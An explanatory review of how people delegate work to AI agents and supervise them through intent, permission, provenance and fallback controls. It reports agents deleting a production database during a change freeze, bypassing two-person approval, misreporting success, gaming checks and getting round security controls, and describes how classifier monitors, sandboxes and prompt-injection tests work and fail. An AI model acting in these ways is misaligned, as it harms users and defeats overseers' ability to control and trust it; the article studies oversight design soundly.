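# Intent, permission, provenance and fallback: how people delegate work to AI agents, and whether ordinary users can supervise it under time pressure

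## Delegating work to an AI agent, and what a supervision interface is for

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other software, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. People use agents to sort mail, fill in web forms, buy things, edit files and write code. An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is a request to a service or program to do something, such as send a message or move a file. Delegation means handing a task to an agent together with some authority to act for the user. A supervision interface is the set of screens and controls that let the user direct, limit, watch, stop and check the agent.

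Definitions of "agent" differ mainly in how much independence they require. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) requires that a system act on a user's behalf under limited direct supervision. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree and looks at how much work the system does between points of human involvement. The second definition is more useful to a designer, because the longer the system works without human involvement, the more the interface has to make up for that absence.

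### What changes when the software acts

In an ordinary mail program, a message lands in the bin because someone dragged it there. Designers call this direct manipulation. In a 1994 remark collected by Elon University, a speaker said that this style requires the user to start every task explicitly and monitor every event. The speaker thought this would have to change if untrained people were to use future computers and networks effectively.

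The change also removes a safeguard that nobody had to design, the user's presence at each step. Wang and colleagues show the difference with three incidents. In February 2023, during a two-hour conversation, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist who wanted it to go back to searching, but he could close the window. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. Also in 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent had an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve production changes and knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours, affecting people who had never used the agent.

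Their full collection holds 695 incidents from two public repositories. They sort these into twelve types of failure, find every type at both low and high autonomy, and conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up, not only on the underlying model. The collection cannot give failure rates, because the repositories gather cases that caused harm or drew public controversy. Incident reports also rarely record approval settings, so the researchers could code autonomy only as low or high. Their conclusion about set-up comes from comparing cases, not from an experiment that varied the set-up. It is still plausible, since a model cannot delete a database it has no access to.

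*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, adds that delegating also assigns responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The framework also separates tasks by whether their effects can be reversed. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending one to an outside address, executing a trade or deleting a database is not. A user who types "Deal with this email" could mean drafting a reply or sending it, and may not have thought about which.

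### One run, from request to report

In an invented example, a user types to an AI assistant on Thursday evening, "Tidy my inbox and get me to the airport tomorrow." The assistant has access to the user's mail, calendar and ride-hailing account, which has a payment card on file. The flight leaves at 9:40.

The request combines two jobs in one sentence and leaves out nearly every condition. A language model interprets it and produces a plan: archive the newsletters, find the flight confirmation, work out when to leave, and book a car. The agent then uses tool calls to search the mail for a flight, open the confirmation, move 412 messages and request a car for 6:50. It gets a result after each call and can change the plan in response. If the search finds two flights, for example, the agent has to pick one or ask the user.

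By this point, the agent has changed things outside the conversation. It has moved messages, charged the user's card and booked a car. It then reports, "Your inbox is tidy and your car arrives at 6:50." The agent generated that sentence, and it may not match what happened in the other systems. The user has seen only the original request and this report.

Someone also had to judge which messages counted as clutter and how early was early enough. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, calls this delegating discretion as well as action. People have long delegated action to machines, from seatbelts to route-finding apps. Discretion is judgement about what procedure to follow, and a short request leaves a good deal of it to the agent.

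### Design models, and why a wrong one costs more here

What a user thinks happened in the middle of a run depends on their mental model, which is a person's working idea of how a thing operates. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave designers the standard vocabulary for this. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) distinguishes the Design Model, which is the designer's conception of a system, from the User's Model, which is the user's conception of it, and the System Image, which is everything about the system that the user meets, including controls, displays, manuals and error messages. Norman explains in *The Design of Everyday Things* that designers cannot talk to each user, so they can convey the Design Model only through the System Image.

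His favourite bad example was his own refrigerator. It had one thermostat and one cooling mechanism, but its two dials, one labelled for each compartment, suggested two independent cooling units. One dial set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. The temperature took 24 hours to settle after any adjustment, and by then the owner had partly forgotten what he had changed.

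Essence of Software's *Conceptual models* objects that Norman blames the wrong part. Relabeling the dials "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would make the image roughly true, but the refrigerator would be no easier to regulate, because it lacks suitable controls. Norman partly concedes this, reporting that he could not set the temperatures accurately even when he was convinced he knew the correct model, and that he was happy with a replacement whose dials worked independently. The objection seems right, and it applies fairly strongly to agents. The design model has to be true of the mechanism before the interface can convey it, so a clear explanation of what an agent may delete is little use if the product cannot prevent the deletion.

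Norman's account of action explains why a mismatch does more harm once an agent does the work. He divides an action into seven stages: form a goal, plan, specify the steps, perform them, perceive the result, interpret it, and compare it with the goal. A person using ordinary software goes through all seven and tends to discover a wrong model early, before it does much harm, such as when a menu lacks the expected command. An agent takes over the planning, specifying and performing. The user still has to perceive, interpret and compare, but for steps they neither chose nor watched. Someone who thinks "tidy" means "archive" may discover weeks later, when looking for a receipt, that the agent was deleting instead.

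Norman warned in 1986 that a powerful, "intelligent" system can turn its user into a passive observer. He also thought that a consistent design model was easy to achieve for specialised tools such as spreadsheets but "perhaps undoable" for general-purpose systems. An agent that accepts any request in plain language is about as general-purpose as software can be. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1997) observed that people who see a system recognise spoken words assume that it understands language fully, and people can easily make the same mistake with a fluent agent.

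*From Use to Oversight* (2026) draws on an older distinction between functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, and structural ones, which cover how it works. Users form a functional model of a chat box in seconds. The airport user knows how to ask for a car but may not know that the assistant reads messages from strangers while it looks for the flight.

### The gap between goal, plan and execution

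A user with an accurate mental model of an agent can still get a bad result. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The plan may not match the goal because the model misreads the request or makes a bad assumption about something the user left out. For example, it might wrongly plan for the return flight. Errors can also occur when the agent carries out the plan, because a tool fails or the agent takes a shortcut. The booking might never go through, for example, but the agent still reports that it booked a car.

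The evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analysis. One task asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method averages each fly's speed first and then averages across flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within tolerance, and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

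The primer therefore argues that oversight is "neither easy, nor natural" and that builders must design the means for it. It disputes OpenAI's assurance, made when it launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, that users are always in control because the product asks permission before consequential actions and lets them interrupt. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. To intervene in time, users first need to know what the system can and cannot do, see its actions, and have control over its behaviour. In the products Passi and Singh observed, builders emphasised intervention most, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

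Raw records are not enough for supervision because they can take too long to read. The primer cites a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a geography question. The answer was two city names, but anyone checking the work would have had 7,230 words to read.

One laboratory's results are not enough to estimate how often agents fail like this, and its staff were testing for failure. But the fly case casts doubt on whether users will catch errors by looking at results, since experts who knew the right method initially passed the wrong one. Passi and Singh accept that better agents will narrow the gap, but argue that reliability also makes users complacent. Experiments on whether users notice faults can test that claim. Reviewing everything is not a solution, because it takes up the time that delegation saved. If builders leave the problem there, the user becomes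 what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that others helped cause.

### Four questions for the designer

A supervision interface has to help its user answer four questions, and each calls for a design model of its own.

- **What do I want?** Intent is the result the user wants, with the conditions it must meet and the things it must leave alone.
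- **What may it do?** Permission is an enforced limit on which actions the agent may take, on what, and for how long.
- **What did it do, and on whose authority?** Provenance is a record linking each action to the request, authority, information and agent that led to it.
- **What happens when it goes wrong?** Fallback covers pausing, stopping, taking over, undoing, and a safe default if nobody answers.

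This grouping brings together design questions from separate literatures and is not a standard. Work on permission, for instance, comes largely from computer security, and work on fallback from safety engineering. Norman came close to the grouping in 1997. He wrote that users should be able to find out what agents had done for them, trace the sequence of acts and undo any of them, and that agents should wait for explicit permission before taking expensive or unwanted actions. He added that nobody yet knew how to do this. Feng and colleagues use a different division, sorting the interfaces of 22 agent systems into six patterns, including user-written rules and sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach.

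The questions need separate answers because an action can pass one model and fail another. The airport assistant could do so in at least these ways:

- **Permission passes, intent fails:** the user allowed it to delete mail, and it deletes the airline's notice of a terminal change.
- **Intent passes, permission fails:** it books the very car the user wanted, on a work card that it had no authority to use.
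- **Permission passes, provenance fails:** it moves the pickup to 5:15, as its settings allow, and no record shows whether the user, the airline or a stranger's email prompted the change.
- **Provenance passes, fallback fails:** the log faithfully records that the driver cancelled at 6:40, and the assistant waits for instructions from a user who is in the shower.

### Who counts as an ordinary user

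An ordinary user is someone with no professional training in software or in supervising automated systems. This includes surgeons and accountants but excludes programmers, as well as airline pilots, who supervise automation for a living. Older research on supervising machines mostly leaves ordinary users out. Wang and colleagues note that it studied trained operators of fixed-function automation, not people who hand over open-ended tasks in everyday language.

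Many newer studies recruit programmers or students instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), for example, examines permission decisions among software practitioners. Almost half of its interviewees described their understanding of their agent's behaviour as partial or absent, yet 73.0% of its survey respondents believed they understood it fully. Both figures are self-assessments, and they come from different groups. The survey figure deserves more suspicion because interviewers can probe an answer with follow-up questions.

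If professionals are unsure how to read a log of commands, ordinary users will probably do worse. This inference is less reliable for other tasks, because programmers may grant agents riskier powers than an ordinary user would, and familiarity may make them quicker to approve. Applying a result from programmers to the person trying to catch the 9:40 flight therefore requires an argument for each task. That person also faces time pressure, meaning they have less time than they need to judge or intervene properly. At 6:40, with the driver gone, they may have ten minutes to work out what the assistant has done and find another car.

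## Intent: what the user wants done and what the agent takes it to mean

Suppose a user's only instruction is "Clean up my inbox." The inbox holds 300 old newsletters and a six-week-old message with a work timesheet attached. Most people would be happy for the agent to delete the newsletters but angry if it deleted the timesheet, even though both are old mail and the instruction could cover either. The user's intent distinguishes them, because it includes what the agent must leave alone.

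### Intent is not the instruction, the plan or the permission

In *Intent and Boundaries*, Hardman describes intent as a stance of mind that explains an action by its purpose. His example is a man who presses a button marked "Watch" on his television because he wants to see a drama. The streaming service treats the press as consent to a more expensive subscription. The man's intent had an unspoken condition, that watching cost nothing extra. It also had levels, since he intended to press the button and, beyond that, to relax. Hardman holds that people intend the consequences they can foresee, but not those they can't. Someone who steps into the rain, for example, intends to get wet.

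By that test, "Clean up my inbox" probably covers moving the newsletters out of sight but not deleting the timesheet, because a user who wanted less clutter would not have foreseen losing a record of their hours. A harder case is an unsubmitted timesheet whose reminders keep arriving. Filling it in and submitting it would stop the reminders, but it would also tell the employer something the user never asked the agent to say. The user may also never have considered whether the newsletters should be archived or deleted, in which case the agent has no existing intention to discover.

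An instruction is only evidence of intent. A plan is the agent's proposal for carrying out that intent, and the agent can follow it perfectly and still produce the wrong result. Permission doesn't show what the user wants either, since a setting that lets the agent delete mail covers timesheets and newsletters equally.

Hardman uses the term "intent boundary" for the point at which an outsider knows too little about someone's purpose to justify the next action. Where that point falls depends on what the outsider knows. An assistant that has watched a user delete forty issues of a newsletter can reasonably delete the next one, while a newly installed assistant should probably ask first.

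### Desired, preserved and observed

Most agent interfaces that show intent at all show it as a list of steps. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, object that a list of steps has no place for what must stay the same. They distinguish plan intent, which concerns what the agent will do next, from state intent, which concerns what must be true when it finishes. They write a task as three states. The desired state holds the values the agent should bring about, the preserved state holds the facts it must not disturb, and the observed state is what the applications actually display. The task counts as done on one condition:

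done ⇔ (observed ⊨ desired) and (observed ⊨ preserved)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". In an invented example, a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's 10:00 meeting to Wednesday without changing the room or the guests.

| Field | Desired | Preserved | Observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Wednesday 10:00 | | Wednesday 10:00 |
| Room | | Room 4 | none |
| Guests | | Ana, Ben, Chidi | Ana, Ben, Chidi |

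The agent has moved the meeting to Wednesday, but another team has Room 4 that day, so the calendar dropped the booking. An agent that judged itself by its instruction would report success. Under this formulation the task is not done, because the observed state satisfies the desired state but violates the preserved one. The two requirements conflict, so a better plan won't help, and the user has to give up either the day or the room. The formulation makes that choice visible, when an agent might otherwise have made it without telling the user.

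Yang and colleagues add two rules about evidence and build them into a prototype called TaskVM. First, a checker separate from the agent must take a fresh look at the screen, because agents often report success too early. Second, the checker must see evidence that the change took place, so that an agent gets no credit for a result that was already in place.

The formulation protects only what somebody listed, and nobody lists everything. It also covers only the end state, so an agent that cancelled the meeting and created an identical one on Wednesday, with the same room and guests, would pass even though three people had received a cancellation notice. The meeting can also fail its purpose with the guest list intact, for example if Ben never works on Wednesdays. In the inbox example, including "anything from my employer" in the preserved state would protect the timesheet, but someone has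 to think of writing it down. So most of the difficulty is in filling in the first two columns.

### Asking, previewing, editing and assuming

When an agent notices a gap in its understanding of what the user wants, it can ask a clarifying question, such as "Archive the newsletters or delete them?" Answering takes the user some time before any work begins, but people seem willing to do it. For *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning mode for a spreadsheet agent and watched 24 spreadsheet users work with it. The users directly answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions.

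Asking users a question doesn't help, though, if they can't answer it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to build a model with a coding agent that would predict which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, so either the participant or the agent had to choose something to stand in for leaving. People with little data-science experience more often left that choice to the agent. Afterwards, 1 of 10 novices could explain what information their model used, compared with 4 of 7 experts. Five of the 12 novices and three of the eight experts could not say whether the data recorded departures, although the written brief had told them. If the agent had asked these people what should count as leaving, many would probably have replied "whatever you think best". The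 sample is small and comes from one company.

A plan preview shows the intended steps before the agent takes them. It lets the user catch a wrong step, such as "delete" where they meant "archive", but it takes time to read. Choosing how much detail to show is difficult. Kumar and colleagues limited their agent to seven steps of one sentence each, which people can read, but a step such as "Remove old newsletters" doesn't show what the agent counts as old or as a newsletter. The agent could remove the timesheet as part of that step, and the user wouldn't see this in the preview. A preview can also differ in form from the plan the agent works from. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent with this difference, which waits for the user to accept the plan shown on the screen.

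Joint editing lets the user add, delete or rewrite steps in the plan. *Magentic-UI* presents this early effort as a way to save effort later and to let the user watch less closely once the agent starts. Joint editing can capture knowledge that the agent lacks, such as the fact that a household has no debts to include in its budget. It requires the most attention of the four methods, and the user can damage a plan that was already sound.

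Stating assumptions takes the least effort. When a user skipped a question, the agent in Kumar and colleagues' design made an assumption and put it in the plan instead of asking again. A line such as "I will treat anything older than 30 days as clutter" would give the timesheet's owner a fair chance to object. The user still has to read the line and see what follows from it. The agent also has to identify its own assumptions, because it will neither ask about nor list one it has missed, such as that "old" means "unwanted".

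### What experienced users say goes wrong

All four methods work mainly before the agent acts, so it matters how much of the trouble starts before then. *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026) offers the broadest collection of users' accounts. Its researchers gathered 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities, several of them devoted to coding tools. They looked for delegation failures, cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and excluded general grumbling and cases where the agent lacked the ability.

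One researcher read posts until they had 15 failures from each community, and the team used those 120 failures to build a first set of categories. A language model then searched larger and larger samples for kinds of failure missing from the set, with a person reviewing each suggestion, until it found no more. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. The model then labelled the whole collection and flagged 4,367 posts containing 6,623 separate failures. Compared with human coding of 95 posts, about 95% of its labels were right, but it found only about two thirds of the failures.

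| Group | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | runs on without progress, wastes time or money, stops too early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | ignores an instruction, departs from the plan, plans badly, fails to adapt | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | misreports its actions, its tools, its surroundings or its sources | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary | does extra work, acts without asking, gets round a control, asks needlessly | 15.7% |
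| Social norms | flatters, gives in to a mistaken user, sounds too certain, overrates its own work | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | reveals data to people or tools that should not have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | passes the check and misses the point | 1.9% |

The adherence group is the most relevant to intent. Bad plans make up 1.8% of all reported failures, while departures from the expected course, including from a plan the user had accepted, make up 11.5%, and breaches of an explicit instruction make up 13.0%. If these proportions are roughly right, previewing the plan addresses the smaller problem, because an agent may show a good plan and then do something else. Previews may partly explain why so few bad plans are reported, since a user who rejects a bad plan has little to complain about afterwards. Many of the broken instructions were about procedure, such as "ask before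 editing", and checking only the final state would miss those breaches.

The share of Reddit posts about a failure cannot show how common it is, because people post about what annoyed them. The researchers therefore surveyed 73 people in July and August 2026. Each participant read definitions and short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories, said whether they had experienced each failure, and rated how serious and how easy to notice it was. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category. The Reddit and survey rankings were essentially uncorrelated (0.03).

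Participants had met the failure in question in 187 of the 365 cases they judged. The most common was an agent giving in to a mistaken user, which 15 of 17 participants had met. Excessive flattery or apology (13 of 16), overconfidence (13 of 17) and running on without progress (11 of 17) were also common. The least common were getting round a security control (5 of 17), gaming the agent's own success measure (4 of 17) and exposing information (1 of 14). These figures count people who have ever met a failure, not failures per task.

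They probably also undercount failures that are hard to notice, because people can't report a failure they missed. The failures that people rated as more serious tended to be the ones they rated as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Getting round a security control and taking a consequential step without asking were both rated serious and hard to notice. Memory is also a weak guide, since only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific delegation failure of their own before seeing any scenarios.

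About 45% of the participants worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and most delegated to agents daily, so they were not ordinary users. They rated needless requests for confirmation among the least serious failures, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale, which suggests that an unnecessary clarifying question is a small nuisance for people like them. Someone hurrying to pack for a flight might rate it as more serious.

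### Does editing the plan improve the result?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest controlled test with members of the public, and the results are discouraging. The researchers recruited 248 people online and gave them six everyday jobs in a simulated environment, including buying currency, setting alarms and booking flights. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both and some neither. Three of the six plans contained a flaw the researchers knew about.

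Editing clearly helped with one flawed plan, which put two currency trades into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so every run failed without editing, and 10% to 13% succeeded with it. On the three tasks whose plans were already perfect, editing made the plans worse. On the alarm task, it also cut the success rate from 95% to 75% among people who had no further chance to correct the agent. Averaged over all six tasks, editing slightly lowered plan quality and made no reliable difference to the outcome, but it increased mental demand, frustration and the feeling of being rushed.

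The main problem was that people could not tell which plans needed work. For the three flawed plans, at most 27% of participants in any group judged the plan's trustworthiness correctly, and being able to edit did not help. One participant left most plans alone because "they looked fine". Even when the plan was sound, the agent failed in about a third of the runs. Correcting the agent's actions during the run helped more in one case, the travel task, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. Stepping in raised success on that task from around 5% to 23%.

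These numbers may not hold for newer agents. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, and the flaw that people managed to fix was a quirk of the plan format. Better models should write fewer bad plans, which would strengthen the case against routine editing because there would be more good plans to spoil. However, the remaining bad plans might be harder to spot. A more serious limit is that participants checked the plan against a task someone else had written, so they had no intent of their own to express.

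Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet study fills that gap, since its 24 users made a budget or schedule for themselves, or chose a holiday or film. Each did one task with the planning mode and one without, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model. Only 10 changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so. The finished workbooks had similar features with or without planning. Planning took longer (10.4 minutes against 8.8), but users then spent fewer turns correcting the result (1.4 against 2.2). They also preferred the planning mode on nearly every measure of creativity and collaboration.

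The drop in corrections may mean that planning produced spreadsheets closer to what people wanted, as the researchers believe. But people were about equally satisfied with both sets of workbooks, and a simpler explanation is that they had the same conversation earlier. The planning mode combined questions, a visible plan and new controls, so the comparison cannot show which of them people liked. It also had a fuller tutorial, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which has since released the feature in Excel.

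Together, the two experiments give little reason to expect that lay users will improve an agent's work by editing its plan. Asking users questions seems more promising, because people answer them and can draw on what they know about their own lives, whereas repairing a plan requires some understanding of how the agent works. No experiment here has compared questions alone with plan editing alone, so this is more a judgement of plausibility than a finding.

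### Wants that appear only once there is something to look at

Users often do not have an intent to state, although everything so far assumes that they do. Kumar and colleagues note from earlier research that people who build spreadsheets for their own use tend to discover their requirements along the way, and most people have at some point learned what they wanted by being given something else. The objection to asking users for the desired state in advance is that they often do not know it yet.

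The spreadsheet study shows that the objection is partly right. Without the planning mode, users voiced 41% of their requirements only after seeing the agent's changes. With it, the share fell to 14%. Being asked questions evidently led users to state many of these requirements earlier, but not all of them.

The usual reply is to pause the work at checkpoints where the user can look and change course. Kumar and colleagues' tool had a button for running only the first few steps of the plan, and 6 of the 24 users pressed it. In an experiment by He and colleagues, participants could not reopen the plan once the agent had started, so a person who saw that a currency trade was missing had no way to add it. One participant asked instead for a cycle of planning, testing, observing and planning again. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users had little control over the plan after their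 first prompt and often felt trapped in a bad course of action. It recommends both reviewing plans beforehand and setting checkpoints during the run.

Checkpoints suit a budget, because a half-finished budget is readable and easy to change. They also suit an inbox if the agent moves the suspected clutter into a folder, shows the user the folder, and deletes nothing until the user has looked. The timesheet's owner then has a chance to find it there. Hardman suggests something similar for the "Watch" button, which would start the film and give the viewer 60 seconds to cancel before any charge. Both arrangements let the user notice a mistake before anything is deleted or charged. Some tasks do not allow that. A user who asks an agent to send a client an apology may realise that the tone is wrong only when the client replies.

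## Permission: what the agent may do, and how the limit is enforced

The request "Get me to the airport tomorrow" doesn't specify which card the agent may use or how much it may spend. Adding "no more than $60" would help, but the agent could still misread or ignore it, because an instruction only influences what the agent tries to do. With a permission, software outside the agent enforces the limit by checking each tool call and blocking any that the permission doesn't cover.

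### The parts of a permission

A complete permission settles six things. For the airport ride they might look like this:

| Part | Airport ride |
|---|---|
| Who grants it | the user, who owns the ride account and the card |
| To which agent | the assistant, and no other program |
| For which action | booking one car |
| On what | the personal card, up to $60, to the airport |
| For how long | until the flight leaves at 9:40 on Friday |
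| How it ends early | the user switches it off, and any later booking fails |

A "Connect your ride account" button settles only the first two rows, so the assistant could order cars to anywhere, at any price, for as long as the connection lasts. If an employer reserves the work card for business trips, the user can't let the assistant charge other trips to it, because the user doesn't have that permission to delegate.

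### Passing on less than one has

The quickest way to let an assistant book a car is to give it the password to the user's ride account. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues call this impersonation in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. The ride company can't tell the assistant's bookings from the user's, and the user can't shut the assistant out without changing their own password. With proper delegation, the assistant gets its own permission, which can be narrower than the user's and which the user can revoke separately.

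The assistant may then pass part of the job to another agent. Suppose the user lets the assistant spend up to $60 on a ride, the assistant lets a booking agent order one car, and the booking agent lets a payment program charge the card once for $48. Each permission falls within the one before it, and the ride company checks the whole chain before taking the money. An attempt to charge $480 would fail the check. If something else goes wrong, each party knows whom it delegated to and can hold them responsible. Bucci and colleagues add that a person or company must ultimately be responsible, such as whoever wrote the prompt or supplied the model, because an agent that exists for a few seconds can't be held accountable.

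Chains also allow a flaw that security researchers call the confused deputy. In the draft's example, Alice asks a program running under Bob's account to write its output to Bob's log file. Alice isn't allowed to write to that file, but the program uses Bob's permission and wipes out its billing records. A booking agent that can charge many customers' cards could make the same mistake if a stranger's request named the airport user's card. The remedy is for each request to carry a permission for the card it names.

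Bucci and colleagues think that forbidding agents to pass permissions on backfires. A delegate who needs help can share the password or relay requests on someone else's behalf, and the records then no longer show who did what. A harder problem is working out beforehand the smallest permission a task needs. A conventional program's steps are written in advance, whereas the assistant may discover at 6:40 that there are no cars and that it needs to buy a train ticket.

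### Four ways to enforce the limit

| Mechanism | Who decides | When | The airport booking | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | the user | as the agent tries to act | the assistant shows the 6:50 car and waits | the user approves without reading, or never answers |
| Standing rules | whoever wrote the rules | in advance | a rule allows rides under $60, so the assistant books without asking | the rule fits the action but not the situation |
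| Review by a model | a second AI model | as the agent tries to act | the model compares the booking with the request and allows it | the model mistakes a vague request for consent |
| Sandbox | whoever sets the boundary | before work begins | the assistant can plan the trip but can't order a car from inside | the boundary lets too much through, or blocks the job |

Most products combine several of these. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules.

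When each action needs approval, the agent proposes a tool call, and the software that would run it pauses and asks the user to allow or deny it. If the agent proposes a car for 6:50, the user can say that it should come at 6:30. This is the only mechanism that shows the action itself to the person who knows its purpose. It also demands the most attention, since a single request to reorganise some code can trigger dozens of prompts, and there is good evidence that people come to approve them without reading. It can cause delays too, because a booking has to wait if the user has gone to bed.

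Standing rules let the assistant act without waiting for approval each time. The user might allow rides under $60 on the personal card, require a prompt above that, and forbid any use of the work card. The software checks each tool call against the rules and applies them the same way every time, but whoever writes the rules has to foresee the case. For example, if the assistant finds two flights in the user's email and books a $48 car for each, both bookings pass because each is under $60.

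Users also tend to loosen their permission rules. Bucci and colleagues describe a wary user who grants each new request, gets tired of being asked, and ends up granting nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports something similar among users of the company's coding agent. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much.

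Some products also let users write plain-language rules in a file that the agent reads. Wang, Li and Tian compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave, because the same model that might go wrong also interprets the rule. Such a rule is an instruction and becomes a permission only if something outside the agent enforces it.

### Review by a second model

The software can ask another AI model, rather than the user, to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such design. Actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.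 It also removes the tools' results, because instructions planted by a stranger would arrive there.

The classifier's fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about what the first flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software escalates to the user. The classifier also checks when an agent hands work to a subagent, because the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message there, and every task would otherwise look authorised.

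Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond the task the user assigned, the second pass raised the share that went unblocked from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "get me to the airport" as permission to book a $180 limousine.

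In a later test, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The safety company Apollo Research then attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic cases, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of those cases it missed fell from 12% to 7%. None of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so this test is weak evidence of how well auto mode works.

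OpenAI has a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex. Claw Times reports that, by OpenAI's own figure, the reviewer catches 90.3% of overreaching actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with a much worse result. Across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in running software systems, Claude Code's auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of those were file edits, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier.

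The results differ so much largely because the tests differ. A reviewer does well on commands that look dangerous in themselves and poorly when the danger depends on what the user meant. Wang, Li and Tian predicted this weakness, arguing that no model can supply information that the user left out of the request. None of the 21 products they studied relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and they took this as a sign that human involvement is valuable. Practice has since moved the other way. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The tests all used coding or similar technical work, so they don't show how well a model judges a traveller's wishes.

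### Confining effects in a sandbox

To set up a sandbox, someone lists the folders and network addresses that the agent may use. The agent then works inside the sandbox without asking permission, and the operating system blocks anything that would cross the boundary unless a user or reviewer approves it. The boundary has to cover both files and the network because, as Anthropic points out, an agent with open network access could send private files to a stranger, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox by tampering with files.

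Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents sandboxing as a way to interrupt users less, and the company reports that it cut prompts by 84% in internal testing. That figure doesn't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which Codex works freely inside a sandbox and a separate agent approves or denies requests to cross its boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

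A sandbox suits coding better than the airport ride. The assistant can rehearse changes to a file on a copy, but it can't rehearse a booking, because the booking has to happen at the ride company. A sandbox that blocks the request prevents the booking, and one that lets it through no longer limits what the assistant orders. Anthropic's documentation also warns that connected services run outside the boundary in one of its sandboxes, and that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read. For everyday purchases, the closest equivalent is probably a prepaid card with $60 on it, which would cap the loss whatever the agent misunderstood but wouldn't prevent it from booking a car for the wrong hour.

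### Permitted but unwanted

Suppose the user has let the assistant manage their calendar. A car is booked for 6:50 and a phone call is scheduled for 7:00. The assistant sees a conflict, so it declines the call and sends apologies. The assistant had permission to do this, but the user had planned to take the call in the car.

One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another granted full permission and found extra files and an edited README, the page that introduces a project. Neither agent clearly broke a limit. In the paper's survey of 107 practitioners, 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, so they already judge requests by more than the type of action.

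Tightening the permission only partly works. A user who forbids the assistant to decline calls might want it to decline one next week. A standing rule or a sandbox applies the same limit in both weeks unless someone writes the difference into it. An approval prompt at least lets the user compare the action with the current request, and a reviewing model can make that comparison itself, which is why the reviewer's difficulty with consent matters so much.

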